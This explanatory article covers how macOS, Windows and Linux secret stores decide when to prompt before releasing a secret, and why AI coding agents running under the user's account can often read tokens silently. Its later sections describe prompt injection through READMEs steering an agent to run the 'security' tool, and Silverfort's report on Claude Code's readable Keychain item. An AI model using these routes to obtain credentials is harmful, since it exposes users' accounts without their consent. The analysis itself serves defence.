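# Desktop secret stores and their access prompts on macOS, Windows and Linux

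## What happens when a program asks a desktop store for a secret?

A secret store is an operating-system or desktop service that keeps passwords, tokens and keys encrypted and gives them to programs on request. macOS has the Keychain, Windows has Credential Manager, and Linux desktops usually have GNOME Keyring or KDE's KWallet. Without a store, a mail program would have to ask the user for the mailbox password every time it checked for messages, or keep the password in an unencrypted file.

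Along with each secret, a store keeps information that helps programs find it. On Linux, programs request secrets from most stores through a shared interface called the Secret Service. The requests travel over the session bus, the message channel shared by programs in one user's desktop session. *Secret Service API Draft* (Walter and Leupold, 2026) defines an item as a secret together with a label and some lookup attributes, which are name-and-value pairs. Items are grouped in collections, which users know as keyrings or wallets. The attributes are not considered secret, and a service may store them on disk unencrypted, so a thief who copies the file may learn which accounts a person has without learning the passwords. Stores that support the interface include GNOME Keyring, KWallet's ksecretd service, the password manager KeePassXC and the newer OO7, according to the documentation of SecretStorage,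 a Python library for the interface.

### What the encryption protects against

Data encrypted at rest can't be read from the disk without the key. GNOME Keyring makes its key from a master password. According to an old GNOME FAQ, it hashes the password between 1,000 and 2,000 times and uses the result to encrypt the keyring with AES-128. The repeated hashing slows down anyone trying to guess the password from a stolen copy of the keyring, but it doesn't make a weak password safe. Since the login password usually opens the keyring too, a weak login password exposes everything in it.

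According to the same FAQ, this arrangement protects stored passwords from someone who takes the disk out of a machine that is switched off, and from another user of the same computer who opens the keyring file or tries to reach the keyring service. The FAQ also lists attacks that remain possible, including one in which a malicious application on the user's own desktop reads passwords from an unlocked keyring. In its statement of security philosophy, GNOME distinguishes passive attackers, who have no access to the user's session, from active attackers, who do. The project aims to keep out passive attackers.

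Every store on the three systems has this limit, and it follows from what encryption does. Once the owner has opened the store, the service has the key and can decrypt any item in it. From then on the encryption protects nothing against a program inside the session, and the outcome depends on which requests the service agrees to answer. (Whether it could sensibly refuse a program that its owner runs is a matter of long dispute.)

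### Whose authority a command carries

A process is a running program. The operating system ties each process to a user account, which determines what the process may access. On Windows, a successful logon produces an access token, an object that records the account and its privileges, and every process that runs for that user has a copy, according to Microsoft's *Access tokens*. (These are different from the access tokens that web services issue.) On Linux, a child process, one started by another process, inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. macOS is also a Unix system and does the same. A few programs, such as sudo, switch to another account as they start, but ordinary developer tools keep the account they inherit.

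A same-user process is any process running under the account that owns the secret. A browser, a game and a newly downloaded script are all same-user processes if that account's user launched them.

An AI coding agent also runs under the user's account. A language model chooses the next action, often a shell command, and the ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries it out. The command runs as a child process of the harness and inherits the user's account, as does anything the command starts. Here, "agent process" means the harness and everything it starts, directly or indirectly. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by default "can do everything the user can do".

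Running a shell command is the broadest thing an agent can do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a way to restrict coding agents, points out that an unrestricted command can read secrets, reach the network, rewrite a project's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges. It also lists the sources of text that reaches the model: a project's README, instruction files that load automatically, and the output of earlier commands. A stranger may have written any of this text, and a sentence in it can steer the agent toward a command the user never wanted. A secret store cannot distinguish that command's request for a secret from one the user wanted, because both come from the same account and very possibly from the same tool.

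This arrangement is usually called ambient authority. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies the term to skills, the bundles of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent, because a skill gets all the privileges of its host process without separate authorization for each credential.

Vendors limit this authority with sandboxes, which are restrictions the operating system enforces on a process and everything it starts. The defaults restrict writing and network access much more than reading. Codex can read files almost anywhere, and according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories. A request to a secret store is usually a message to a running service, so the sandbox must block that channel to stop the request, whatever its rules about files.

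On Windows, which stored credentials a program can read depends on the account it runs under. According to Microsoft's *CredReadW*, Credential Manager uses the set of credentials that belongs to the logon session of the requesting process. Codex's Windows sandbox runs commands under a separate local user that Codex creates for the purpose, so a sandboxed command should find that user's credentials, which are presumably few, and none of the developer's.

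### Unlocking, approving a caller, checking for a person

Three separate checks can occur before a program receives a secret. People easily confuse them because each appears as a dialog box that interrupts work, and the user may have to enter a password.

**Unlocking** decrypts a whole store or collection, and the unlock prompt asks for the password needed to do this. Most people seldom see the prompt because logging in already unlocks the store. Apple's *Login keychain* says that a Mac's default keychain opens at login and has the same password as the account unless the owner changes it. GNOME's FAQ describes the same arrangement on Linux. The store stays unlocked until something locks it again, such as a logout or a timer. Apple's *If your Mac keeps asking for your keychain password* explains that the owner can set the keychain to lock after a chosen number of minutes or whenever the computer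 sleeps.

Unlocking a store for one program often opens it to others. Walter and Leupold's specification allows a service either to unlock a collection for a single client or to let every client read what one of them has unlocked. GNOME Keyring does the latter, and its FAQ says that any application with the user's privileges can read whatever is unlocked. When someone types a password so that the mail program can fetch messages, the other programs in the session can therefore read the collection too.

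**Approving a caller** means deciding whether one program may access one item in a store that is already open. The caller is the process that sends the request to the store, which may not be the program that needs the secret. macOS keeps an access control list (ACL) on items in its older type of keychain, recording which applications may perform which operations without asking the user. According to Apple's *Access Control Lists*, if the calling application is on the list for that operation, it gets access silently. Otherwise, the user gets an access prompt with the choices Deny, Allow and Always Allow.

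The user's answer determines how often the prompt returns. Apple's current user guide, *Allow apps to access your keychain*, labels the middle choice "Allow Once", and the prompt returns the next time the application requests the password. "Always Allow" puts the application on the list, and Apple gives no expiry date for that permission, so a careless click can grant access for years.

The two prompts have different causes, and people who confuse them look for the wrong remedy. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your keychain work?* (2017) describes a Mac user who has to keep entering the keychain password. Most often the keychain is locking itself after a while. A locked keychain brings up the dialog even for applications on the list, so it can look as if macOS has stopped trusting one of them.

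Many stores don't check which program is requesting a secret. Walter and Leupold's draft doesn't require any form of access control and leaves it up to each service. On Windows, the function that reads a stored credential takes its name and type and returns either the credential or an error code. It has no step for anyone to approve the program.

**A presence check** asks for evidence that a person is at the machine for this particular read, by fingerprint, face, PIN or password. It belongs to the item and applies even to programs on a trusted list. The application's developer sets it up when storing the secret, as Apple's *Accessing keychain items with Face ID or Touch ID* shows. Apple's *userPresence* defines the constraint as access with either biometry or the device passcode. For Macs, Apple's *On Mac Keychains* places this kind of control in the newer data protection keychain, which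 is available only to code that can carry an entitlement, a permission inside the program's code signature. Apps can carry one, but a code library can't and depends on the app that loads it.

A strict presence check covers only one read of a secret, but developers can loosen this. OWASP's iOS demonstration *MASTG-DEMO-0043* mentions that an app may set a "reuse duration", during which one successful check covers further reads. For those later reads, the check shows only that a person was present recently.

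Coding agents also show their own permission prompts, which are independent of the store. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the user before running most commands. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions, a separate classifier model reviews actions and the user sees far fewer prompts. In both modes, the decision is whether to run a command, and it comes before the store receives any request. Approval covers everything the command then does. Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can still write files anywhere the user's account can, and the same reasoning applies to reading a stored token.

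### From an instruction to a released token

Suppose a developer tells an agent to deploy a website. Some weeks ago, the deployment tool saved an access token issued by the hosting company in the secret store. The token is a string that lets a program act on the developer's hosting account without a password.

1. The model proposes the command that runs the deployment tool. Depending on its mode, the agent may ask the developer for permission. The store plays no part yet.
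2. The harness starts a shell and the shell starts the deployment tool. Each new process takes on the developer's account.
3. The tool, or a small helper program that it launches, sends the store a request for the token. This last process is the caller. The instruction to deploy the website does not travel with the request.
4. *The store could stop here and ask for its password.* On Linux the reply to a search comes in two lists, one of unlocked items and one of locked items. If the token is on the locked list, the caller has to request an unlock, and the service then displays any prompt on the caller's behalf. After an ordinary login the collection is usually open, and nothing appears.
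5. *The store could stop here and ask whether this caller may have this item.* macOS makes this check for items with an ACL. Credential Manager has no such step.
6. *The store could stop here and ask for a fingerprint or a PIN.* It will do so only if whoever saved the token asked for that protection at the time.
7. The store hands over the token. Its control ends at this point. The tool uploads the website, and if it also happens to print the token in an error message, the harness passes that output back to the model along with everything else.

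An hour later the developer asks for a small correction, and the agent deploys again. The steps are the same, so the second run can show fewer prompts only if the system saved answers from the first.

The agent could also start a program other than the deployment tool and have it request the same item. The unlocked collection would be just as accessible to that program. A check on the caller is the only control that could detect the different program, and only a presence check would require a person to respond regardless of which program made the request.

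### Does the first read prompt, does the second, and whom does the prompt name?

These three questions distinguish the designs on macOS, Windows and Linux. The answers apply when the owner has logged in normally and has not changed the settings, and the agent process runs under the owner's account outside any sandbox.

The first read is the agent process's first request for an item that another program saved. If no prompt appears, the owner's only consent was logging in, which happened before the agent had a task. The second read shows whether the store prompts each time or prompts once and saves the answer. This matters because an agent may run the same tool dozens of times in an afternoon, and a single answer from the morning could cover every run.

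Users need to know which program is asking for a secret to make an informed decision, so the name in the prompt matters. Open Radar's *Keychain prompts for permission to use private key*, a bug report about macOS 10.12, quotes one such dialog as "codesign wants to access key", followed by the name of the key. The program requesting access there is codesign, Apple's tool for signing software. If an agent ran a build script that called codesign, the developer would presumably see the same message, with no mention of the script or the agent.

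## When does macOS ask before it releases a Keychain item?

The codesign dialog came from the older of two keychains that macOS runs side by side. Apple's developer technical note *TN3137* calls it the file-based keychain. The newer one, the data protection keychain, originated on iOS and reached the Mac with macOS 10.9. Only the file-based keychain prompts the user to allow or deny a program access to an item. In the data protection keychain, access depends on the program's signed entitlements, and a program without the right one is refused without a dialog.

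A program's developer determines which keychain holds the secrets it saves. Apple's current programming interface works with both, but it uses the file-based keychain unless the developer sets an option. The technical note describes that keychain as "on the road to deprecation", but a lot of software still depends on it. In *Locked Down Passkey and Keychain Backups*, Tsai (2026) quotes the Mac developer Jeff Johnson, who says that Chrome, the mail program MailMate and Zoom use the login keychain and that he keeps a code-signing certificate there too. The login keychain belongs to one user, while another file-based keychain, called System, serves the whole computer. A program's search normally covers both.

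### The lock and the list of trusted applications

A background process called securityd runs the file-based keychain and makes the decisions about its items. Apple has published its source code. Release 59754.80.3 is several years old, but parts of it still seem to be in use. In a later thread on Apple's developer forum, *Login Keychain Access Autmation*, a developer who kept getting dialogs posted three lines from the system log, all of which match messages in that release. One of them, "client is not Apple-signed", had worried the developer, but it is harmless in the published code. It means that the caller failed securityd's check for Apple's own keychain migration program, which is exempt from prompts. Every other developer's program fails this check.

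If the keychain has locked since login, macOS first asks the user to unlock it. Once the keychain is open, securityd looks in the item's ACL for an entry that covers the requested operation, such as reading a password or signing a document with a private key. An entry can cover several operations and has its own list of applications. According to Apple, if no entry covers the operation, the request fails without showing the user anything, and the calling application must handle the failure.

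If an entry covers the operation, whether macOS asks depends on the entry's list of applications. A missing list has a very different effect from an empty one.

| Application list in the entry | Result for the caller |
|---|---|
| Absent | Any program passes this check |
| Empty | No program passes without an access prompt |
| One or more named applications | The named applications pass, and any other program causes an access prompt |

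If an item has no list of trusted applications, Keychain Access, Apple's program for inspecting keychains, shows the setting as "Allow all applications to access this item". An empty list is the strictest setting, and some owners choose it.

Most items have a named list with one application on it. When a program saves an item without specifying who may read it, macOS puts that program on the list. It can then read its own password back silently, while a different program brings up the prompt. This is the usual arrangement behind the deployment tool that saves a token and uses it again weeks later. (Items that people create through Apple's `security` command-line tool are an important exception.)

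### Partition lists

A program that passes the ordinary ACL evaluation must also pass a second check, in which securityd compares the program's code-signing origin with the item's partition list (Apple's *acls.cpp*). The list is stored in the ACL as its own entry. Apple's *acl_partition* makes that entry always fail in the ordinary evaluation, so it can't grant access and only stores the list for the second check.

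A code signature is a cryptographic seal on a program that reveals later changes and can identify the signer. Apple's *clientid.cpp* turns each caller's signature into one of five kinds of label.

| Label | Programs that get it |
|---|---|
| `apple:` | Apple's own programs, apart from the `security` tool |
| `apple-tool:` | The `security` tool |
| `teamid:` and a team identifier | Programs from the App Store, and programs that a developer signs with a certificate from Apple |
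| `unsigned:` | Programs without a signature |
| `cdhash:` and a hash of the code | Programs with a signature that fits none of the other rows |

Programs that developers compile on their own machines usually get the last label. On Macs with Apple processors, the build tools add a signature with no certificate, because macOS won't run unsigned native code.

The `security` tool works with keychains from the terminal. Apple signs it, but it has a different label from Safari and Mail "so it can't automatically peek into Apple's own" items, according to a comment in the source. With the same label, it would pass the second check on those apps' items. Any script can start the tool, so trusting it with Apple's items would in effect mean trusting every program that can run a command, including an agent process.

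The partition check explains a recurring complaint on the developer forum. In *Getting prompt for accessing key in keychain even when access is allowed*, Dhananjay describes importing a certificate and its private key into the login keychain with Keychain Access. Dhananjay's command-line tool then caused a prompt whenever it used the key. Neither allowing all applications to use the key nor adding the tool to the key's access list by name stopped the prompts. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, attributed them to a cross-team check, which triggers an alert when a program from one developer team tries to use an item created by another team or by the system.

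The setting had no effect because Keychain Access edits only the application list. Its editor doesn't support partition lists, as Quinn explained in *Login Keychain Access Autmation*, and Apple offers developers no public interface for changing them. macOS may therefore still ask before releasing an item that Keychain Access shows as available to all applications. The developer in that thread found that the same edit did stop the prompts for a key in the System keychain, and nobody there explained the difference.

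If the caller's label is not on the list, securityd can prompt the user to accept or reject it, but only if the operation counts as a read and the caller's request permits a dialog. Otherwise, the request fails silently.

Some items have no partition list. According to a comment in the source, this happens in a keychain that macOS has recently upgraded. When a program that has passed the ACL requests such an item, securityd normally creates the list, adds the program's label and allows access. The first approved program therefore determines which origin the item will accept from then on. For keychains in an older file format, securityd skips the partition check.

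The published code blocks the obvious way for an agent process to add its own label. A program can change the partition entry only if it presents credentials that open the keychain itself, which for a login keychain normally means the password. Permission to edit the rest of an ACL isn't enough.

### What Deny, Allow and Always Allow change

Apple's *acl_keychain.cpp*, which handles the dialog, checks the caller's signature again before displaying it. If the program has no signature or a broken one, the code can suppress the dialog, depending on the item's flags and securityd's defaults. If the signature check fails unexpectedly, it always suppresses the dialog. A suppressed dialog counts as a refusal. Any details about the requester in the dialog come from the calling process. The code uses no information about the parent process, which might be an agent.

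**Deny** refuses the current request. The published code does not record the refusal, so the dialog appears again if the program repeats the request. An agent that retries a failed command could show its user the same dialog several times in a minute.

**Allow** also leaves the record unchanged, which is why the prompt returns at the next request.

**Always Allow** puts the caller's code-signing identity at the front of the trusted list in the item's record and adds the caller's label to the partition list. The new permission covers the operations in that ACL entry, so permission to read a password doesn't automatically include permission to do everything else with it.

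This is why Dhananjay's edits and an answer in the dialog can have different results. Editing the item in Keychain Access changes one of the two lists, while clicking Always Allow changes both, or only the partition list if the program has already passed the ACL.

The code can also show careful users two dialogs for a single read. If a program fails both checks and the user clicks Allow, that answer satisfies the ACL for this request but adds no label, so the partition check then fails and can display a second dialog. Clicking Always Allow in the first dialog adds the label before the partition check runs, so one dialog is enough. People who have to approve each tool twice will probably learn to click Always Allow.

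Clicking Always Allow sometimes approves only the current request. This happens if the calling program's file has disappeared from the disk since the program started, or if the item's ACL doesn't have the usual structure, because securityd then has nowhere to insert the new entry.

In the published code, the user has to type the keychain password if the item's ACL entry carries a flag that requires it, or if the calling application's own settings require it. The source gives Keychain Access as the example of such an application. For other requests, clicking a button is enough. Newer systems may ask for the password more often. The developer in *Login Keychain Access Autmation* had to enter the login password when a program signed data with a key from the login keychain, and allowing all applications didn't change that.

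### When an update brings the prompt back

An ordinary application update shouldn't cause a new prompt. The trusted list records the application's signing identity, and a new version still matches it if the same developer signs it in the same way. The partition label contains the team identifier, which also stays the same. If an application has no stable signing identity, neither check has anything lasting to match.

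Locally built programs often have no signing certificate, so macOS identifies them by a hash of their code. Because the hash changes whenever the code does, a developer who clicks Always Allow will see the prompt again after the next build that changes the code. If a coding agent spends an afternoon editing, compiling and running a program that reads a Keychain item, someone will have to answer the prompt again after each such build.

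All unsigned programs share one label, so once an owner permanently approves one of them for an item, the others also pass that item's partition check. Only the item's list of trusted applications then distinguishes the approved program from the rest.

### The data protection keychain refuses without asking

Each user has one data protection keychain. Its items belong to access groups, and macOS uses the entitlements in a program's code signature to determine which groups the program may use. A program can't see items outside its groups. As Quinn explained on the forum, the file-based keychain lets a program find another team's item but displays an alert when the program tries to use it.

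If an agent process reads an item in the file-based keychain and no dialog appears, the process may well have the secret. If it looks for another team's item in the data protection keychain, no dialog appears because the search finds nothing. The owner then has no decision to make and can't click Always Allow by mistake.

Command-line tools seldom qualify for this keychain, according to Apple's technical note. A provisioning profile has to authorise the necessary entitlements, and the program must include that profile in a folder structure like an application's. A command-line tool is usually a single file, with nowhere to put the profile. Apple suggests wrapping the tool in a dummy application, but that is a fair amount of packaging for a small utility, and it works only if the developer distributes the tool as a signed product.

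Scripts are probably in the same position as code libraries, because a Python script, for example, runs inside the Python interpreter, and macOS examines the interpreter's signature. Background services that run outside a user's login session can't use the data protection keychain, however their developers package them.

Agents run many command-line tools and scripts. When these tools store tokens in a macOS keychain, they usually use the file-based one. Whether macOS then releases a token depends on ACLs, partition lists and how someone answered earlier prompts.

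To move an existing program to the newer keychain, its developer must choose that keychain explicitly and migrate the stored items, which requires reading them from the old keychain first. Quinn advised one company against attempting this in a bug-fix release.

### The login keychain since macOS 26.4

Apple began changing how macOS protects the login keychain with macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026 (Apple, *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4*, 2026). Apple did not publicly explain the changes until months later. In the meantime, developers and users inferred most of them from what had stopped working.

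In the thread *SecItemCopyMatching returns errSecAuthFailed (-25293) after macOS 26.4 upgrade*, Quinn confirmed that macOS 26.4 had "significant changes to how we unlock the login keychain". Quinn later confirmed additional security hardening in *SecKeychainUnlock fails with -25293 for login.keychain-db in Authorization Plugin pre-session context*, but withheld the details until Apple had reviewed them. According to *Updating a user’s login keychain after a password change*, some operations now have to come from the right context and, as Quinn understood it, also need the data protection keychain to be unlocked.

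The clearest change in macOS 26.4 was that copied login keychains stopped opening with the login password. Someone on the forum, in *password to unlock login keychain in 26.4?*, duplicated the login keychain file and found that the password opened the copy on the same Mac under 26.3 but not under 26.4. Trouton (2026), in *Manually copying login keychain files from one Mac to another no longer works*, reported the same failure between two Macs. Trouton attributed it to part of the key now staying in the first Mac's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that holds keys and doesn't release them.

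The Secure Enclave can't be the whole explanation. Howard Oakley of the Eclectic Light Company, whose tests Tsai quotes, copied a login keychain from one virtual machine to another and couldn't open it either, although neither virtual machine had access to a Secure Enclave. Apple's Migration Assistant did transfer the contents between virtual machines.

Apple has since revised its technical note to have backup programs save a folder of special system keys, according to *Controlled Craziness* (2026), the blog of the backup software company Shirt Pocket. System Integrity Protection, which reserves certain activities for programs that Apple authorises, stops ordinary programs from reading that folder during normal use. Reading a copied keychain now requires these keys as well as the keychain file and the login password, which used to be enough. This protects a copied keychain file much better,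 but it offers no protection against a program that requests an item on the original Mac while the keychain is open.

The changes to unlocking are harder to interpret. In *Calling SecKeychainUnlock with a locked keychain and an invalid password returns errSecSuccess*, a developer locked the login keychain and then tried to unlock it with a wrong password. macOS 26.3 returned an error, but 26.4 reported success. Quinn said this was a side effect of the hardening effort and couldn't easily be undone. macOS 26.4 may have opened the login keychain with a key that the login session already held, whatever password was supplied. If so, locking the keychain by hand would have given little protection against other programs in the same session.

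The behaviour had apparently changed again by macOS 26.6. The developer who wrote about authorization plug-ins, which run during login, tested right and wrong passwords on that version. Within an active session, only the right one worked. Before the session began, both failed, although earlier versions had accepted the right one. Quinn thought it reasonable for macOS to stop programs from unlocking a user's login keychain outside the login session. Apple also fixed a flaw in 26.6 that might have let an attacker "modify the state of the Keychain", according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-43728* (2026). Apple hasn't connected that flaw with the wrong-password result.

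Some people lost access for a while. One company found that keychain reads failed for more than seven minutes after the upgrade to 26.4, although the keychain's status was shown as unlocked. Locking it and having the user re-enter the password fixed the problem. On another Mac, running 26.4.1, the login process couldn't open the keychain, so it moved it aside and created an empty one, and Chrome and Teams lost their logins. *macOS 26 4 1 Deployment Blocker* (tonyyo11) describes repeated requests for the keychain password at login and gives a workaround for people who sign in with smart cards. *macos 26 4 and custom keychain doesnt unlock* (arekm) describes a problem with keychains that users had created themselves, where correct passwords failed in the graphical dialog but worked on the command line.

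Repeated keychain prompts may also come from crashes in securityd rather than a change to the per-item rules. In *Repeated login Keychain prompts and securityd crash after app upgrade*, a company reported that customers on macOS 26.6 kept getting login keychain prompts after upgrading its application, and asked whether the items' ACLs had gone stale. On one machine, securityd had crashed 22 times in a week. The company suspected that macOS asked for the keychain password again after each crash, which would explain why unrelated applications were also affected. Apple's own Wi-Fi service triggered the same error without the company's software. Quinn described a regression that a security fix had introduced in later releases of macOS 26, and believed that Apple had fixed it in 27.2 and probably in 26.7.2.

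Apple's statements concern unlocking, copying and the contexts in which a program may do either. They don't announce a new rule for trusted applications or partition lists. The keychain is still open after a normal login, so an agent's request for an item most likely goes through the same checks as on macOS 26.3. This isn't certain, because Apple says the file-based keychain is still changing, and The Eclectic Light Company lists the `security` tool among the changes.

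macOS 27, called Golden Gate, appears among Apple's September releases in Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026). The restriction on copying seems to have carried over. Tsai quotes a user who erased a Mac for a clean installation of macOS 27 and then restored the login keychain by hand. The keychain opened and listed its entries, but it rejected the correct password when the user tried to reveal one. The published reports on macOS 27 describe no change to the access prompt itself.

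## Why can an agent often read a Keychain item without a prompt?

Published accounts of the login keychain contradict each other. Sharon, in *Stop Your Coding Agent From Stealing Production Secrets*, warns that any process, including a coding agent's terminal, can read it silently while the user is logged in. *Skipping the lock*, a report on Claude Code by the security company Silverfort, quotes the documentation for Electron, a framework for building desktop applications, as saying that other applications can't load an Electron application's keys from the Keychain "without user override".

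Both accounts are right because they describe items created by different programs. Sharon's sample program runs Apple's `security` tool to save and read each secret, rather than calling Apple's Keychain interface itself. macOS records the tool as the item's creator, so no dialog appears when the same tool later requests the secret. An Electron application saves its key from its own signed process, so macOS records the application as the creator and shows the access prompt when any other program requests the key.

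Sharon's remedy is to keep production secrets in a separate keychain that locks after every use. The user then gets a prompt to unlock the keychain, but each item's list of trusted applications doesn't change.

### Which program counts as the caller

The keychain's background process, securityd, identifies a caller by its code signature. In Apple's published source, securityd receives an audit token, a kernel record that identifies the process at the other end of the connection, and uses it to look up that process's signature. The caller's identity does not depend on which program started the process.

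When an agent starts a shell that runs the `security` tool to request an item, the caller is the `security` tool. The caller is the same if a developer types the command in a terminal or a malicious installation script runs it, so securityd can't distinguish these requests. For the same reason, adding the terminal application or the agent to an item's trusted list has no effect on requests from separate programs that it starts.

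In Apple's source, a program's signature can mark it as a host, which allows the pieces of code it runs, called guests, to have their own identities. Without that mark, securityd uses the identity of the whole process. macOS could therefore tell two scripts in one interpreter apart on the trusted list, but only if the interpreter's developer had built it as a host. Even then, securityd works out one partition label for the whole process, whichever guest is active.

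### Items saved through the `security` tool

According to Apple's manual for the `security` tool, which Silverfort quotes, the application that creates a Keychain item is trusted to access it by default. This default works well for a program that calls the Keychain interface directly. If a program instead creates the item through `security`, the tool becomes the trusted application. The tool's label, `apple-tool:`, also goes on the partition list, so a later request through the tool passes both of securityd's checks.

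If a Keychain item trusts only the `security` tool, any program in the user's session can get the secret by running the tool. The item still looks well protected in Keychain Access because its list of trusted applications has a single entry. The tool has a separate label that keeps it out of Safari's and Mail's items, but the label doesn't protect items that the tool itself created.

A developer can change the default when saving an item with the tool. The `-T` option names an application to trust. If the name is empty, no application is trusted and every read causes a prompt. The `-A` option lets any application read the item without a prompt.

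Using `-T` to name the program that owns the secret would put that program on the trusted list, but the partition list would presumably still contain only the `security` tool's label, so the program's own direct request would fail the second check. The tool can edit partition lists, but this requires the keychain's password, according to the manual page *security(1)*. Silverfort concludes that the tool can't bind an item to the program that called it and that developers need Apple's native interface for that.

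Developers probably use the tool anyway because it is convenient. A script can run a command-line program in one line, whereas Apple's interface requires compiled code or a library that wraps it. The reads also work without a prompt, so neither the developer nor the user has a reason to inspect the ACL.

Signing keys have a similar weakness. According to the manual page, a key's owner has to put `apple:` on its partition list to let Apple's codesign tool use it. If the trusted list also names codesign, any process running as the same user can start codesign and have it sign a program. An agent could therefore produce software with the developer's signature without ever receiving the key.

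### Scripts that share an interpreter

When a script tries to read a Keychain item, macOS checks the signature of the interpreter running the script. *Cached Token Theft* (Naunheim, 2026) examines how this affects PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting environment, on a Mac. When someone signs in to Microsoft's cloud services with PowerShell's Azure or Microsoft Graph modules, the modules save tokens in the Keychain, which authorises the PowerShell interpreter, `pwsh`, to read them. Any script that the user runs in PowerShell can then read the tokens without a prompt, even in a different session. This includes scripts that an agent writes after the user has signed in.

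Microsoft's Teams and Outlook are better protected on the managed Macs that Naunheim describes. A separate component called a broker signs in on their behalf and stores the refresh token, a long-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens, where only the broker can read it. Each application receives only an access token, which it saves in an item that other applications can't open. The PowerShell modules also use a broker on Windows, but the versions that Naunheim tested on macOS failed to use one. Among other precautions, Naunheim suggests limiting a sign-in to one PowerShell process.

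The same reasoning should apply to Python and to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. If a Python script calls the Keychain interface from inside the interpreter, the trusted application is that copy of Python. Every other script that copy runs has the same identity, whoever wrote it.

Many developers have several copies of Python, and it matters which one saved the item. As with any program, the permission survives an upgrade only if that copy has a stable signing identity. If a Python script runs the `security` tool instead of calling the Keychain interface itself, the caller is `security`, so it doesn't matter which copy of Python ran the script.

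Developers can avoid a shared identity by including an interpreter in their own signed program. Electron applications, for example, contain their own JavaScript engine, so macOS checks the application's signature when one requests an item.

### Permissions that users widen later

An item with a short list of trusted applications can lose that protection through one click. Suppose an agent uses the `security` tool to request a key that a browser saved. The tool isn't on the list, so macOS shows an access prompt. If the user clicks Always Allow, any process running as that user can then read the key through the tool.

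The wording of the prompt makes this mistake easy. *Claude Code Keychain Prompt Keeps Reappearing on macOS (ACL Invalidation)* (2026), a page on one user's wiki, reproduces a dialog that begins "security wants to access key" and then includes the name of Claude Code's item. The dialog doesn't show which program started the `security` tool. Someone who has just opened Claude Code will naturally assume that Claude Code did, and "security" sounds more like a part of macOS than a tool that any script can run.

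According to the wiki, the prompt kept returning after the user had clicked Always Allow. One possible explanation given there is that updates to Claude Code change its signature, but this fits poorly because the caller was Apple's tool, whose signature doesn't change when Claude Code does. Another is that Claude Code recreates the item when it refreshes a token and so discards the permission. However, an item that the tool had just recreated should trust the tool by default and cause no prompt. The cause remains unclear, and not every Mac behaves exactly as the published rules predict.

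Owners can also use Keychain Access to let all applications access an item, but this leaves the partition list in place, so whether macOS prompts still depends on which program created the item. Requests through the `security` tool don't trigger a prompt if the tool created the item, but they may if a signed application created it.

The table shows the expected results for an unlocked file-based keychain. Except where noted, these results assume that nobody has chosen Always Allow at an earlier prompt.

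| How the item was created | Caller | Access prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| A signed application saved it through Apple's interface | The same application | No |
| A signed application saved it through Apple's interface | The `security` tool or another developer's program | Yes |
| A signed application saved it, and the user later clicked Always Allow for the `security` tool | The `security` tool, whoever started it | No |
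| A signed application saved it, and the owner later opened it to all applications | The `security` tool | Probably, because of the partition list |
| A program saved it through the `security` tool with the default settings | The `security` tool, whoever started it | No |
| A program saved it through the `security` tool with the default settings | The program itself, using Apple's interface | Yes |
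| A program saved it through the `security` tool with no trusted application | Any program | Yes |
| A program saved it through the `security` tool and opened it to all applications | The `security` tool | No |
| A script saved it from inside a shared interpreter | Another script in the same interpreter | No |

A program that saves its secret through the `security` tool would trigger a prompt if it later read the item directly, but an unrelated script could read the item through `security` without one.

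An agent that can run shell commands can choose which program requests a Keychain item. A trusted browser is of limited use to it, because a browser doesn't print its encryption key when another program starts it. The `security` tool and script interpreters, however, run whatever commands or scripts they are given, including ones that print a secret. If one of these programs is on an item's trusted list, the agent can use it to read the item, however restrictive the other trusted programs are.

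### Claude Code and Claude Desktop

In July 2026 Silverfort reported that any process under a Mac user's account could read the login stored by Anthropic's Claude Code without a password or a fingerprint. The version it tested, 2.1.185, created its Keychain item by running the `security` tool without any access options. This made the tool the item's only trusted application, so other processes could read the item through it. The Keychain does encrypt the credentials on disk, and Anthropic's documentation lists Keychain storage among Claude Code's safeguards.

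The item held more than one credential. Silverfort found an access token and a refresh token for the user's Anthropic account. The same item also stores secrets for plugins and login tokens for any connected MCP servers, which give the agent access to outside services such as a company's code repository. One silent read could therefore expose accounts at several companies. (On Windows and Linux, Claude Code keeps its credentials in a file.)

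Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, instead protects the same kind of secret with safeStorage, a part of Electron that puts an encryption key in the Keychain and the encrypted tokens in an ordinary file. The trusted list on the key's item contains only the signed Claude application, and the partition list contains Anthropic's developer team. A program can copy the file, but it can't decrypt the tokens without the key.

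When Silverfort used the `security` tool to request Claude Desktop's key, macOS asked for the password twice. This fits the published code for securityd, which can show one dialog for each failed check.

Silverfort describes the difference as a missing re-authentication step, which could mislead readers about what Claude Desktop does. Claude Desktop can read its own key without a prompt because it is on the key's access list. The dialog is an access prompt that appears when a different program requests the key. Nothing in Silverfort's account suggests that Claude Desktop checks that the user is present each time it reads the key.

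Storing only an encryption key in the Keychain isn't enough to protect the credentials it encrypts. Cloudflare's *Store Wrangler's OAuth credentials in your OS keychain* (2026) announced a similar arrangement for Wrangler, its command-line developer tool. If users opt in, Wrangler encrypts the credentials file and stores the key in the operating system's keychain. On a Mac, this protects the credentials from a program that only searches files for tokens. If a program requests the key from the Keychain, the ACL Wrangler gave the item determines whether it can read the key without a prompt. If the ACL trusts the `security` tool, the program can use that tool to get the key and decrypt the file.

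Anthropic could give Claude Code the same protection as Claude Desktop. Silverfort checked the code signatures of both programs and found that Claude Code's signature would also support a properly restricted Keychain item. Silverfort recommends that Claude Code create the item through Apple's native interface, which would bind the item to Claude Code's own signature.

This change would separate the agent's harness from the commands it runs. Claude Code could still read its login silently when it connects to Anthropic. If a hidden instruction in a README led the model to run the `security` tool, the caller would be a different program, and the user would see a prompt. At present, both requests come from the `security` tool. Existing items would keep their old ACLs, so Claude Code would also have to recreate them.

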